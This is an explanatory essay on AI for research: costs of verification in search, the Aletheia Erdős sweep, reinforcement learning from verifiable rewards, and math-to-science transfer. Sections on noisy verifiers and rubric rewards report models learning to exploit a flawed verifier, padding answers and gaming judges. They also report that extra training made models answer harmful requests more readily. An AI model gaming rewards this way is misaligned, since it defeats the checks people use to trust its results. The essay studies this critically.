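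Repeating the test on every answer that passed would remove most of the false ones. If the errors are independent, 20% of the answers that pass twice are true, and 80% of those that pass three times. The extra tests add little to the total cost because few answers reach them. But they take another six weeks, and the three rounds together reject almost half of the true answers.

Screening candidates cheaply before the first experiment would save far more. Suppose a $1 computer simulation had the same error rates as the experiment, and its errors were independent of the experiment's. Only about 5% of the candidates would go on to the laboratory, and the cost per true answer would fall from $2.5 million to about $160,000. Few fields have simulations that good for the questions researchers most want to answer.

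Cheaper checks save little once most of the money goes on generating attempts. In the proof column, free checking would save only $10 of the $1,010. Real attempts can cost much more than $1. In a test on open Erdős problems, Epoch AI gives each model one attempt per problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. If every attempt used the full $300 and one in a thousand succeeded, a solution would cost $300,000 even with free checking. Only cheaper attempts or a higher *p* would lower that cost.

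### The Aletheia sweep

*Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes a large Google DeepMind search in enough detail to put actual numbers into the model. Between 2 and 9 December 2025, the company's agent Aletheia tried all 700 problems then listed as open on the Erdős problems website. Its built-in verifier, which checks proofs written in ordinary language, passed 212 of the answers. Mathematicians graded those 212 and reached a verdict on 200. They marked the other 12 as ambiguous, in some cases because the question was open-ended.

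| Outcome | Answers | Share of the 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 | 68.5% |
| Technically correct | 63 | 31.5% |
| Correct and answering the intended question | 13 | 6.5% |
| Apparently new, in whole or in part | 4 | 2% |

The 13 answers are among the 63, and the 4 are among the 13.

Aletheia's own check filtered out 488 answers that the mathematicians would otherwise have had to grade, but more than two-thirds of the ones they did grade were flawed. Nobody graded the 488, so *s* and *p* are unknown, though the counts give a minimum for *f*. If all 488 were wrong, the verifier accepted 137 of 625 wrong answers, or 22%. If some were right, there were fewer wrong answers in total, and *f* was higher.

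13 out of 700 isn't a reliable estimate of *p*, because the verifier may have rejected some good answers and nine of the 13 weren't new. For five of those nine, Aletheia had found a published solution. It had worked out the other four itself, but they were already in the literature and it may have absorbed them in training. Feng and colleagues judged that none of the four new answers would make a research paper on its own.

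People did the laborious checking. Most of the team were not specialists in the relevant areas, so they quickly cut the list to 27 candidates for a smaller group of experts to check. The team had to grade about 15 answers for each one that answered the intended question, and 50 for each apparently new result. Graders also sometimes disagreed. Four of the five mathematicians who graded a proof for problem 1051 accepted it, but the fifth rejected it because an important step relied on unspecified "standard comparison theorems", and they still disagreed after discussing it. Expert graders therefore also have an *s* and an *f*.

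Terence Tao advised the team to emphasise these figures. Feng and colleagues add that people who say AI is accelerating science tend to cite cases where it was faster than a person, and leave out the hours others spent on wrong answers and searching for earlier solutions. In the model's terms, they quote *g* for a successful attempt when the real total is (*g* + *v*)/(*ps*).

### Correct answers to the wrong questions

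The fall from 63 to 13 was due to specification error. Fifty of the proofs were valid but answered questions Erdős had not meant to ask, often ones with trivial answers. Most of these errors came from ambiguous terms. "Convolution", for example, can mean either of two operations, and nobody had told Aletheia which conventions the website used. In other cases the website had copied a problem wrongly, or Erdős had left something out. The website copied problem 75, about infinite graphs, faithfully from one of his papers, but the paper's wording was faulty.

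Even famous conjectures have this problem. Vaught's conjecture is roughly that a certain kind of collection is either countable or as large as the set of real numbers. The continuum hypothesis rules out any size in between, so the conjecture follows trivially from it. *OpenFrontiers* (2026), a collection of open research problems, excludes one version of the conjecture for this reason.

A proof checker would not have caught the 50 valid proofs that did not address the intended question. If Lean had checked each answer against Aletheia's interpretation of the question, it would have rejected the 137 flawed proofs and accepted the 63 valid ones, but only 21% of the accepted answers would have addressed the intended question. In *DeepMind's Aletheia Erdos problem* (Asher, 2026), a discussion among Lean users, Joseph Myers similarly expected formalisation to separate the 137 from the 63, but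 not to show whether the proved statements were interesting.

Kevin Barreto, a member of the Aletheia team, said in the same discussion that he had pushed for automatic formalisation, but that the team decided against it because checking the statements would have taken too much effort. This cost arises once per question, not once per attempt. If it is *c*, a solution to a single question costs

*c* + (*g* + *v*)/(*ps*).

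*c* hardly matters for the Riemann hypothesis, since one short statement can be used for millions of attempts, but it can be the largest item in a sweep of 700 questions with one attempt each.

Specification errors also occur outside mathematics. In a blog post on the limits of verification, Alperen Keles observes that a perfect prover does not supply good theorems about a piece of software, since somebody still has to decide what the software should do. In medicine, a test showing that a compound kills tumour cells in a dish does not show that it will help patients.

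Mathematicians also had to find out whether each result was new, which Lean cannot check either. This was the longest step of the Aletheia study. At one stage the team counted nine new autonomous solutions, but the number fell to four as team members and outside experts found earlier work.

### Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards

In the search model *p* is fixed, but training can raise it. In reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, a model practises on questions and receives a reward when an automatic verifier accepts its answer. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, trace the name to a training recipe called Tülu 3 and credit the DeepSeek-R1 model with making the method popular. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, break one round of a common version into four steps:

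1. The model writes several answers to the same question.
2. The verifier gives each answer a reward, usually 1 if it accepts the answer and 0 if it does not.
3. The training program subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards vary.
4. The program adjusts the model so that answers with positive scores become more likely and answers with negative scores become less likely.

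Suppose the model writes eight answers and the verifier accepts two. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each accepted answer scores +1.73 and each rejected one −0.58. The program then makes the model more likely to produce the reasoning in the two accepted answers, without anyone having to explain why they were right.

If all eight answers fail, they score zero and the model learns nothing from the question. This happens often when *p* is small. If *p* is one in a thousand, only about one in 125 groups of eight contains a right answer. Training therefore depends on questions that the model can already solve occasionally.

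#### Noise

A right answer earns an average reward of *s* and a wrong one earns *f*, so what the model can learn depends on the difference, *s* − *f*. Rad and colleagues worked this out for an idealised model, in which *p* changes over time at the rate

d*p*/d*t* = *η* (*s* − *f*) *p*²(1 − *p*)² / *σ*,

where *η* sets the size of each adjustment and *σ* is the standard deviation of the rewards. The model improves if *s* is greater than *f*, learns nothing if they are equal and gets worse if *f* is greater. The researchers saw the same pattern when they deliberately corrupted the rewards of a small language model that was learning to write Python code.

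The equation also shows why verifier noise slows learning most on hard questions. If a verifier accepts every right answer and 5% of the wrong ones, learning is about 5% slower than with a perfect verifier when the model is right half the time. When the model is right once in a thousand attempts, learning is about seven times slower, because most of the rewards go to wrong answers.

This analysis assumes that the errors are random. Gupta and Joshi reviewed 58 studies of faulty verifiers and concluded that the kind of error matters more than how often it occurs. Random errors mostly slow training, but training can stall or collapse if the model can learn to cause false acceptances. In one experiment, researchers gave an arithmetic verifier a flaw triggered by the word "python". The model learned to exploit it, and its accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% after training with a sound verifier.

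Specification errors are worse in training than in search because training rewards a model for using a loophole it finds. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit that reported 4,833 findings across five benchmarks, including vacuous statements and loopholes that inflate scores, as well as statements that nobody could prove.

Verifiers are weaker outside mathematics. The review reports that simple answer-matching programs almost never accept a wrong answer in mathematics and recognise 86–93% of right ones, but on general science questions they recognise only 35–58% of right answers. Other language models can judge answers that don't fit a fixed format, but they tend to accept too readily, and some have approved a response that consisted of a single colon. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces corrections for both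 wrong acceptances and wrong rejections, which improved training. Gupta and Joshi note that nobody has tested such corrections against errors that a model can learn to exploit.

#### Delay and price

Training requires far more checks than a typical research project. A modest run of 500 updates, each using 100 questions with eight answers per question, needs 400,000 checks. These would cost $4,000 at one cent each and $800 million at $2,000 each. If every check took three weeks, the run would last 29 years, even with enough equipment to do all 800 checks for an update at the same time.

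Zitnik (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, contrasts biomedicine with mathematics and program search. In mathematics and program search, candidate answers can be verified with almost no resources, often as soon as a system generates them, while each biomedical test is slow, expensive and only partly informative. An AI scientist in biology would have to learn from sparse, delayed and noisy feedback.

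A model can train on past experiments as well as new ones. When it predicts the result of a past experiment, checking the answer means looking up the recorded result, much like checking a competition answer against a known solution. But these records cover only questions someone has already asked, and they contain the errors of the original experiments.

Training in mathematics could also help biology indirectly. The number of experiments per accepted true answer is 1/(*ps*), so if practice on proofs doubled *p* for biological hypotheses, biologists would need half as many experiments, though each would take as long as before.

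### Easy to check but hard to find

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), the AI researcher Jason Wei claimed that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. He defined verifiability by five properties: people agree on what a good answer is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the result closely tracks the quality of the answer, and answers are easy to rank from worse to better. He predicted that AI will solve every task that is "possible to solve and easy to verify", and will do so within a few years for solvable tasks with all five properties.

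Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, took a similar view later that year. In a passage that Willison (2025) quotes, he argued that what matters is how far an AI system can practise a task, which requires being able to start again, make many attempts and receive a reward.

Wei supports his claim by observing that AI has so far solved most proposed benchmarks, and that most of them are easy to check. But he also notes that a benchmark without the first four properties would struggle to become popular. His sample therefore contains few hard-to-check tasks, and we can't tell from it how much worse AI does on them. The condition "possible to solve" also makes the prediction hard to refute, because its defenders can say that any problem AI hasn't solved was impossible.

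Keles objects that easy checking is not enough and that the real requirement is verifiable progress, meaning some way to tell that one failed attempt was better than another. His example is splitting a large number into prime factors, where a wrong guess gives little indication of how wrong it is. In the earlier example of 8,633, the product of 89 and 97, dividing by 13 leaves a remainder of 1, which looks like a near miss, while dividing by 88, right next to a true factor, leaves 9. A learner can't use these remainders to work towards the answer.

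The cost formula leads to the same conclusion. If generating and checking an attempt cost a tenth of a cent, but only one attempt in a trillion were right, a solution would still cost $1 billion. Good answers must be common enough among the attempts for a search to find them or for training to have something to reward. In Rad and colleagues' equation, even with a perfect verifier, learning is about 850 times slower when *p* is 0.001 than when it is 0.1.

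Wei's fifth property, the ability to rank answers, partly answers this objection, so the objection counts more against the slogan than against his full list. Checking intermediate steps is another way to measure progress. Suppose an argument has ten steps and a system gets each one right half the time. If the verifier can judge only the finished argument, one attempt in 1,024 succeeds, and the system has to write about 10,000 steps on average. If the system can check each step before going on, it needs about 20. Lean can check lemmas separately in this way, whereas a long experiment may produce no useful information until it ends. But checking each lemma saves work only if someone knows which lemmas lead to the theorem, because a system can keep proving correct lemmas without getting any closer to it.

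Wang, Motwani and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification*, collected 113 mostly unsolved problems that are hard to solve but have answers that are easy for a program to check. In some, the task is to find an exact formula for a quantity that mathematicians know only as a decimal. The program accepts a formula if its value matches the decimal up to 20 digits, which is strong evidence but not a proof. The prompt shows at most five digits, to discourage models from fitting a formula to the number.

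Most leading models scored below 10% on these problems. GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol each found three new results. Both are older than GPT-6 Astra, so newer models may well do better. Checking an answer took little effort for every problem in the set, so that effort cannot explain why the models solved a few and failed on the rest.

The M23 problem, which a team working with AI solved in August, is similar. The task is to find a polynomial with a particular set of symmetries. A computer can quickly test any candidate, but when Epoch AI released the problem, it said that no known technique, including highly optimised searches, could find a correct one. Raising *p* required better ideas.

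Epoch AI also warned that AI might be unusually good at open problems whose solutions a program can check. If so, success on such problems would not carry over to the rest of mathematics, let alone to biology. Wei's law is more convincing as an account of where AI can practise easily than as a forecast of what it will solve. AI can practise more easily in mathematics and programming than on Wei's own example of a hard case, a diet of bison and broccoli, because anyone can propose the diet in a moment but finding out whether it is good for people would take years.

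### The steps that AI does not speed up

Even a perfect problem-solver speeds up only part of a project. Suppose a share *a* of the work becomes *k* times faster and the rest takes as long as before. If the whole project used to take one unit of time, the slow part still takes 1 − *a* and the fast part now takes *a*/*k*. The old time divided by the new time is

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *a*) + *a*/*k*).

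Computer scientists know this as Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who made the argument in 1967 about computers with several processors.

A ten-week biology project might involve six weeks of reading, planning and analysis and four weeks of growing cells. If AI does the first part 100 times faster, that part takes about ten hours, but growing the cells still takes four weeks. The project now takes 28.4 days instead of 70, a speed-up of about 2.5 times. An infinitely fast AI system would save only about another ten hours.

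| Share of the work that AI speeds up | 10 times faster | 100 times faster | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

The timeline of the Aletheia study shows the same effect. The agent took about a week in December to try the 700 problems, but the team was still revising its counts on 5 February. An agent 100 times faster would have saved about one week out of nine. Faster generation can also leave a backlog of unchecked work. Liu notes that about half of the manuscripts in the October release were unverified when released.

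The formula assumes that AI doesn't change how long the slow part takes, but it might. AI might choose better experiments, so that fewer are needed. If this halved the biology project's laboratory time, the speed-up would rise from 2.5 to 4.9. If AI instead produced so many plausible candidates that the laboratory work doubled, the speed-up would fall to 1.2.

The value of *a* is also easy to overestimate, because it is a share of the project's total time, not of its tasks or output. AI could write nearly all of a company's code and still speed up its research only slightly if the researchers had spent most of their time waiting for training runs and deciding what to try next.

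## Experiments on whether training in mathematics helps in other subjects

If practice on proofs also made a model better at biology, a laboratory could reach each discovery with fewer experiments. Researchers test for this transfer by training a model on mathematics and then examining it in other subjects. The training often raises scores in science and programming. The size of the gain depends on the model, the length of the training and, surprisingly often, whether the model has learned to write its answer in the place the grading program checks.

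### One model trained in two ways

Many of the later experiments respond to one that Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) described in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* They started from Qwen3-14B-Base, an open Alibaba model with 14 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They trained one copy by imitation, also called supervised fine-tuning. A larger model solved about 47,000 mathematics problems, and the copy learned to reproduce its correct solutions word by word. They trained another copy by reinforcement learning, in which it wrote its own solutions and earned a reward when the final answer was right.

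*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, October 2026) repeated the experiment with the same base model and nearly the same problems. The table gives the scores from both experiments in per cent.

| Test | Before, 2025 | Imitation, 2025 | Reinforcement, 2025 | Before, 2026 | Imitation, 2026 | Reinforcement, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 13.0 | 52.0 | 55.7 | 14.3 | 63.0 | 33.1 |
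| Graduate science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 | 42.4 | 56.1 | 47.3 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 | 29.4 | 18.8 | 35.3 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 | 54.3 | 61.8 | 66.1 |
| Healthcare exams (HEAD-QA) | 37.6 | 34.8 | 40.2 | 36.1 | 36.4 | 37.0 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 | 66.2 | 22.0 | 59.6 |
| Spotting made-up content (HaluEval) | 35.7 | 2.3 | 40.7 | 35.8 | 0.0 | 29.1 |

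Huan and colleagues concluded that gains from reinforcement learning in mathematics carry over to other subjects, while imitation often makes a model forget what it knew. They also tested more than 20 existing models and calculated an index for each by dividing its average relative gain outside mathematics by its average relative gain in mathematics. For example, a model whose scores rise by 50% in mathematics and 10% in other subjects has an index of 20%.

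The paper's abstract says that most of the models failed to transfer their gains in mathematics to other subjects, but 14 of the 15 models it lists had a positive transfer index on other reasoning tests. The losses came mainly on tasks that need little reasoning, such as following instructions. On these tasks, all nine models trained by imitation got worse, compared with only one of the six trained by reinforcement learning.

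The planning scores show how misleading such gains can be. The base model scored 10.7% on these multiple-choice questions in 2025, which is worse than guessing, but the same model scored 54.3% a year later. In 2025 it probably gave many correct answers in a form that the marking program could not read. If so, most of the 55-point gain from reinforcement learning that year came from the model learning to format its answers, which would explain why the gain in 2026 was only 12 points.

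Some of the forgetting may have the same cause. The imitation-trained copy scored zero on HaluEval in 2026, although randomly guessing what was made up would have scored higher.

Leaving out the planning test gives a fairer estimate of transfer. Reinforcement learning raised the average score on the science, programming and healthcare tests by 9.5 percentage points in 2025 and 3.9 in 2026. The 2026 copy had also improved much less at mathematics, so it had less improvement to transfer.

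Cheng, Huang and colleagues gave the same training to Gemma-3-12B-IT, a Google model already trained to follow instructions. Its science score fell from 38.1% to 35.9%, a difference of about four questions on a 198-question test. When they collected 1,024 answers to each question, Gemma's score fell only from 39.0% to 38.6%, while Qwen's rose from 36.7% to 46.0%, so only Qwen's change looks real. Gemma also improved little at mathematics, gaining 2.5 points on AIME 2024, so its result is weak evidence of whether a large improvement in mathematics would have helped it in other subjects.

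### Imitation with more training

Later work has superseded the 2025 conclusion that imitating worked solutions in mathematics helps little in other subjects. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, trained Qwen3-14B-Base on about 20,000 such solutions. After one pass through the data, they saw the same weak transfer as Huan's team. When they continued to eight passes, scores in several other subjects fell at first, then recovered and ended well above their starting point. The science score rose from 44.1% to 63.3% and the programming score from 37.5% to 55.1%, although the added training included no science or programming.

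The science score still rose to 53.0% when Ren and colleagues replaced the problems with worked solutions to Countdown, a toy arithmetic game. They suggest that the model learned habits that are useful in any subject, such as checking its work and abandoning approaches that fail.

Weaker models gained little from the same solutions and mostly learned to write at length. If the benefit keeps growing with model strength, the companies' largest models should transfer more than these small ones do, but experiments of this size can't show how much more. The training also made models more likely to answer harmful requests, sometimes after reasoning that the purpose was educational.

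Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* that earlier comparisons gave imitation training too little data. In their reinforcement learning runs, a model with seven billion parameters wrote eight solutions to each problem, while the imitation-trained copy saw only one. Reinforcement learning on mathematics raised the model's average score on 12 other tests from 33.8% to 43.8%, and imitating one solution per problem produced a lower average. When they trained the copy on as many solutions as reinforcement learning had used, about 138,000 including wrong ones, the two methods did about equally well. Imitating a mixture with 10% of the solutions from a larger model worked better still.

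However, the other 90% of that mixture came from a model already trained with reinforcement learning, so this method still depends on reinforcement learning. The format problem also recurs. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test, the base model scored 9.2%, the reinforcement-trained model 45.7% and one imitation-trained version 1.1%, which is again worse than guessing.

By contrast, *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) reports a result that favors reinforcement learning over imitation. On artificial logic problems, imitation reached 97.3% and reinforcement learning 90.3%, yet only reinforcement learning improved the model's scores on other tests. Rewards unrelated to correctness did not help, so extra practice alone does not explain the benefit. The dispute over methods is still open. More important here, several of these groups now agree that a model can get better at science questions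 by training only on mathematics.

### Subjects that need training of their own

In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) trained models of 7 and 32 billion parameters on 3,000 questions from one of six subjects at a time and tested each model on all six. The subjects were mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles, simulation (predicting what a program will do without running it) and questions about tables.

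The models improved readily at mathematics, programming and science when trained on other subjects. Improving at logic, simulation and tables mostly required training on those subjects, though the larger model showed modest transfer to tables. Within a subject, scores rose more on the easier tests than on the hard ones. Training on all six subjects together worked about as well as training on the target subject alone, and sometimes better.

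Training in mathematics failed most clearly to help with zebra puzzles, in which the solver works out from clues who lives in which house. Two open models with seven billion parameters that other groups had trained mainly on mathematics scored 1% or less. A model that Cheng, Hao and colleagues trained on the full collection, which includes such puzzles, scored 39%. Even at 32 billion parameters, the mathematics-focused models scored about 1%. On graduate science questions, however, one of those larger models beat the one trained on all six subjects, by 55.7% to 50.6%.

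Cheng, Hao and colleagues think the difference comes from the base model's pretraining data. The Qwen models were pretrained on a lot of mathematics, code and science, so further training in any of these could bring out knowledge they already had. Puzzles and tables were rarer in the data, so the models had to learn those skills during the further training. This is a plausible guess, but the experiment did not vary the pretraining data, and the puzzles also differ from the other tasks in format and difficulty. If the guess is right, transfer should be weakest for laboratory skills that people seldom write down.

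Later experiments found a similar pattern. In *When Domains Interact* (2026), a four-billion-parameter model improved at mathematics after training in any of four subjects. Its science scores improved less readily, and its logic and puzzle scores depended mainly on practice in those subjects. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) found that training in mathematics helped other subjects the most, and that writing database queries was the most isolated subject.

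Training on harder mathematics does not necessarily help more in other subjects. When Cheng, Hao and colleagues trained the smaller model mainly on the difficult problems instead of the full range, its score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.8% to 21.7%, but its score on a test of simple programming fell from 82.3% to 73.1%. A company that trains a model on harder and harder theorems can't assume that the benefits in other subjects will keep growing.

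Cheng, Huang and colleagues offer a mathematical account of why the same training can help in one place and hurt in another. In their idealised model, an answer begins with the choice of a strategy, and reinforcement learning changes how often the model chooses each one. For a new question, let *S* be the strategies that training on similar problems supports most, and *V* the strategies that would work. After long training,

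probability of choosing a strategy that works = P(*S* and *V*) / P(*S*),

where both probabilities on the right are those of the base model. Suppose the base model reasons in steps 20% of the time, searches through cases 30% of the time and recalls a fact 50% of the time, and that mathematics rewards the first two equally. Training removes recall, and the model now reasons in steps 40% of the time and searches 60% of the time. On a physics question that only stepwise reasoning can solve, its chance of a suitable strategy doubles from 20% to 40%. On a question that only recall can answer, the chance falls from 50% to zero.

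The evidence from real models is less clear. Over 240 questions, the average number of different strategies Qwen used per question fell from 3.2 to 2.7 after training in mathematics, as the theory would suggest. But about 13% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that had not appeared in 16 answers from the base model. Those strategies may have been new, or they may have been too rare to appear in 16 tries.

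### Rewards without an exact verifier

Instead of relying on transfer, researchers can train a model directly in the other subject, but they then need a way to reward answers that no program can check exactly. One solution is a learned judge, a second model that determines whether an answer earns the reward. For science questions, Cheng, Hao and colleagues used a small judge that compared the model's answer with a reference answer to check whether the two meant the same thing.

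Other judges learn from comparisons. *Cross-Domain Hybrid OPD for Generalizable Search Agents* (2026) uses a standard method in which the judge gives each answer a score *r*, and training adjusts the scores to fit a record of which answers were preferred. The predicted chance that answer A beats answer B is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*_A − *r*_B)).

Equal scores mean a 50% chance, and a one-point lead means 73%. Once trained, the judge can score answers that nobody has compared.

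A marking scheme, or rubric, splits the judgement of an answer into smaller ones. Somebody lists what a good answer should contain and gives each item a weight, and a model checks the items one by one. A scheme for a proposed experiment might give three marks for a control group, two for a large enough sample and one for naming a likely source of error. A proposal with only the first two would earn 5/6 of the reward. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) points out that exact checking is a special case in which the only item is whether the answer is correct.

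*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of such methods, reports that one group trained a model with exact checks on closed questions and marking schemes on open ones, and that the combination beat either kind of reward alone. Another group used marking schemes in mathematics itself to penalise bad reasoning that reached the right answer.

*Where and What to Reward?* (2026) separates the effects of the training questions and the reward in models with three to eight billion parameters. Training on ordinary chat requests with a learned judge improved performance in mathematics and programming almost as much as training on mathematics with an exact verifier. Gains on open-ended tasks required a learned judge, and an exact verifier soon stopped helping regardless of the questions. These results weaken the case that mathematics is uniquely good for training, at least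 for small models. Much of what these models gain seems to be ability that many kinds of training can bring out.

All these rewards are easier to game than a proof checker. A model trained on the scheme for experiments could learn to add a sentence about control groups to every proposal, whether or not the control made sense. If the people who compared answers tended to prefer long ones, the model will learn to pad. In an extreme case from the studies Gupta and Joshi reviewed, judges approved an answer that was just a single colon. More detailed schemes close some of these loopholes, but a model can also satisfy each new item in words alone.

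Using a judge to compare answers with a reference, or grading them with a marking scheme, extends training to more kinds of exam question, but both methods have a more basic limit for research. The first requires somebody to have the answer already, and the second requires somebody who knows what a good answer looks like. When nobody knows the answer, a marking scheme can reward a sensible plan, but it can't establish whether the plan's hypothesis is true.

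### The companies' claim that their methods are general

OpenAI has committed heavily to the expectation that a single general model will outperform specialised models at their own tasks. Its chief research officer, Mark Chen, described the company as "bitter lesson-pilled" in The Economist's *AI companies want to become frontier scientific researchers*. The "bitter lesson" is AI researcher Rich Sutton's observation that systems for chess, speech recognition and other tasks improved once people stopped building in their own ideas of how to do them.

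That lesson suggests that the same training method will work in many subjects, given enough computing and a suitable reward. The experiments across six subjects support this for test questions. But skill gained in mathematics may not carry over to biology, and the zebra puzzles show that it does not always carry over even to logic. OpenAI could therefore be right about the method and still need a great deal of biological data.

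The Economist cites as support one study of transfer in the opposite direction. A team led by Yong Liu of Shanghai Jiao Tong University trained a version of Qwen on questions about the folded shapes of proteins. *Does Learning Protein Folding Generalize to Broader Reasoning?* (2026) reports that the model's average score on ten tests of spatial, graph, scientific and general reasoning rose from 45.1% to 48.3%, with a gain on every test. Training on random or shuffled structures helped much less or did harm, so the real shapes must have contributed something. The study was well controlled, but a gain of three points is far from general scientific ability.

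Some in the industry are less confident than Chen. The Economist reports a worry that work on scientific problems will make models more "jagged", superhuman in some fields and laughably wrong in others. Google DeepMind has had much of its scientific success with specialised systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, although its recent "co-scientist" is built from general Gemini models.

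A company could directly test whether training in mathematics helps in other subjects by training two large models that differ only in whether their training includes mathematics, then publishing both models' scores in those subjects. Chen's argument rests on an analogy with earlier AI systems, and the public experiments used models with at most 32 billion parameters.

### Better exam scores and better searches

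Even that test would measure transfer from one exam to another. The questions in these experiments have known answers, many are multiple choice, and a model can finish each in minutes. They are closer to competition problems than to research, so the experiments show that training on one kind of competition-style problem can help with other kinds.

An exam score measures how often a model is right on its first attempt, but a research search may make thousands of attempts and need only one to succeed. Cheng, Huang and colleagues measured both kinds of success. Training in mathematics raised Qwen's first-attempt score on AIME 2024 from 16% to 33%. With 1,024 attempts per problem, though, the base model solved 27 of the 30 problems and the trained model solved 25. On the 2025 contest, the trained model solved 25 and the base model 23. On a reasoning task called BoxNet, where the base model rarely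 succeeded, training raised the share of problems solved at least once from 34% to 51%.

The same training can therefore raise a model's exam scores and make it either better or worse at searching for answers, depending on the problems. The version of this experiment useful to a laboratory would give both models the same unanswered questions, test their proposals at the bench and count how many each got right.

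## Exam questions and research questions in physics, chemistry and biology

OpenAI's FrontierScience test, from December 2025, gave the same models olympiad and research questions in physics, chemistry and biology, so it can show whether the gap between competition and research performance extends beyond mathematics. OpenAI's best model scored 77% on the olympiad questions and 25% on the research ones.

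### FrontierScience

According to *FrontierScience* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), 42 former olympiad medallists and national team coaches wrote the olympiad part. Each question has one short answer, which is a number or formula in physics and chemistry and a phrase in biology. One biology question describes cells treated with two drugs, gives the lengths of the RNA they produced, and asks what controls how the cells edit it. The answer is "RNA polymerase elongation rate", or how fast an enzyme copies the gene.

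For the research part, 45 scientists, from doctoral candidates to professors, wrote tasks that resemble pieces of a real project and take at least three to five hours. GPT-5 marks each answer out of ten points using a scheme specific to the task, and an answer needs seven to pass. In a task about a family of dyes, an answer gets a full point for explaining why the usual one-step synthesis gives chemists little control over the molecule, and half a point if it mentions the limits of older methods without that explanation.

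The table includes launch scores from The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 tops OpenAI's new FrontierScience test but struggles with real research problems*.

| Model | Olympiad part | Research part |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 77% | 25% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 71% | 18% |
| Grok 4 | 66% | 16% |
| GPT-4o | 12% | under 1% |

This resembles the gap in mathematics, but the two parts differ in how they are graded as well as in the kind of thinking they need. A program can check short answers, but a model has to judge long ones, and OpenAI expects the research scores to be noisier. The question writers also discarded or changed questions that OpenAI's own models answered well, which lowered those models' scores.

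The pass mark complicates the comparison further. Suppose a marking scheme has ten one-point items and a model gets each one right with probability *q*, independently of the others. Then

P(pass) = Σ C(10, *k*) *q*^*k* (1 − *q*)^(10 − *k*), summed from *k* = 7 to *k* = 10,

where C(10, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from ten. A model with *q* = 0.54 passes about 25% of the tasks, one with *q* = 0.6 passes 38%, and one with *q* = 0.8 passes 88%. GPT-5.2 could therefore have earned more than half the marks while failing three-quarters of the tasks.

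A small improvement in the answers can also raise the score a lot. LLM Stats' *FrontierScience Research* lists Muse Spark, which Meta released in April 2026, at 38.3%. In this simplified model, going from 25% to 38% takes only about six more marks in every hundred. Muse Spark is the only system listed, so the list is a poor guide to what the strongest systems of late 2026 would score.

Even the research part contains no research problems in the strict sense, because the people who wrote the tasks already knew what a good answer looked like. In one chemistry task, chemists have already made a new kind of polymer (a long chain molecule) that might conduct electricity, and the model has to explain why their method worked. Chemists need that skill, but the model doesn't have to discover the polymer or the method itself.

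### Unpublished calculations in physics

Physicists have built tests closer to their daily work. CritPt, which Zhu, Tian and colleagues introduced in 2025, contains 71 challenges that more than 50 physicists drew from their unpublished research. Each challenge is the size of a small project and has an answer that a program can check. At launch the best model solved about 10% of them, even with coding tools.

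A year later, GPT-6 Astra correctly answered 49 of the 50 problems in a different unpublished set. Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected these problems for *TheoPhysEval* from specialists in fields ranging from fluid flow to cosmology. They looked through the problems in CritPt and other collections and judged their own to be more advanced on average, so they could not easily explain why scores on their problems were so much higher. They raise the possibility that some physics tests mark answers inaccurately.

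In a typical TheoPhysEval problem, the solver has to find the Page time of a theoretical model of a black hole, which is roughly when the radiation leaving the hole starts to carry information out. This requires finding a published paper that solved a similar problem in five dimensions, adapting its equations to four dimensions and solving them numerically, taking care at points where they break down. One of the paper's authors needed about a day. Two of the weaker agents used the five-dimensional formulas unchanged.

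Each agent tried all the problems with web access and again without it:

| Agent's model | With web access | Without |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 98% | 92% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 92% | 92% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 68% | 62% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 54% | 50% |
| GLM 5.3 | 42% | 52% |

Astra's answers cost an average of $2.33 each. Its score at first looked closer to 90%, according to *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (Kagan-Kans, 2026). When the organisers showed Astra the official solutions and asked where it had gone wrong, it replied that the official solutions were wrong. The specialists rechecked their work and found subtle errors, and their corrected answers agreed with Astra's.

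The only problem the agent failed to solve was finding an equation that would produce a given curve. The intended solution depends partly on a play on the question's wording. No other agent solved the problem either.

Two limitations don't change the main finding much. Each agent attempted the 50 problems only once, so a score of 98% is compatible with a true success rate from about 89% to nearly 100%. Some contributors had also used AI to work out their own solutions, so Chandra and colleagues can't rule out that a few answers had leaked.

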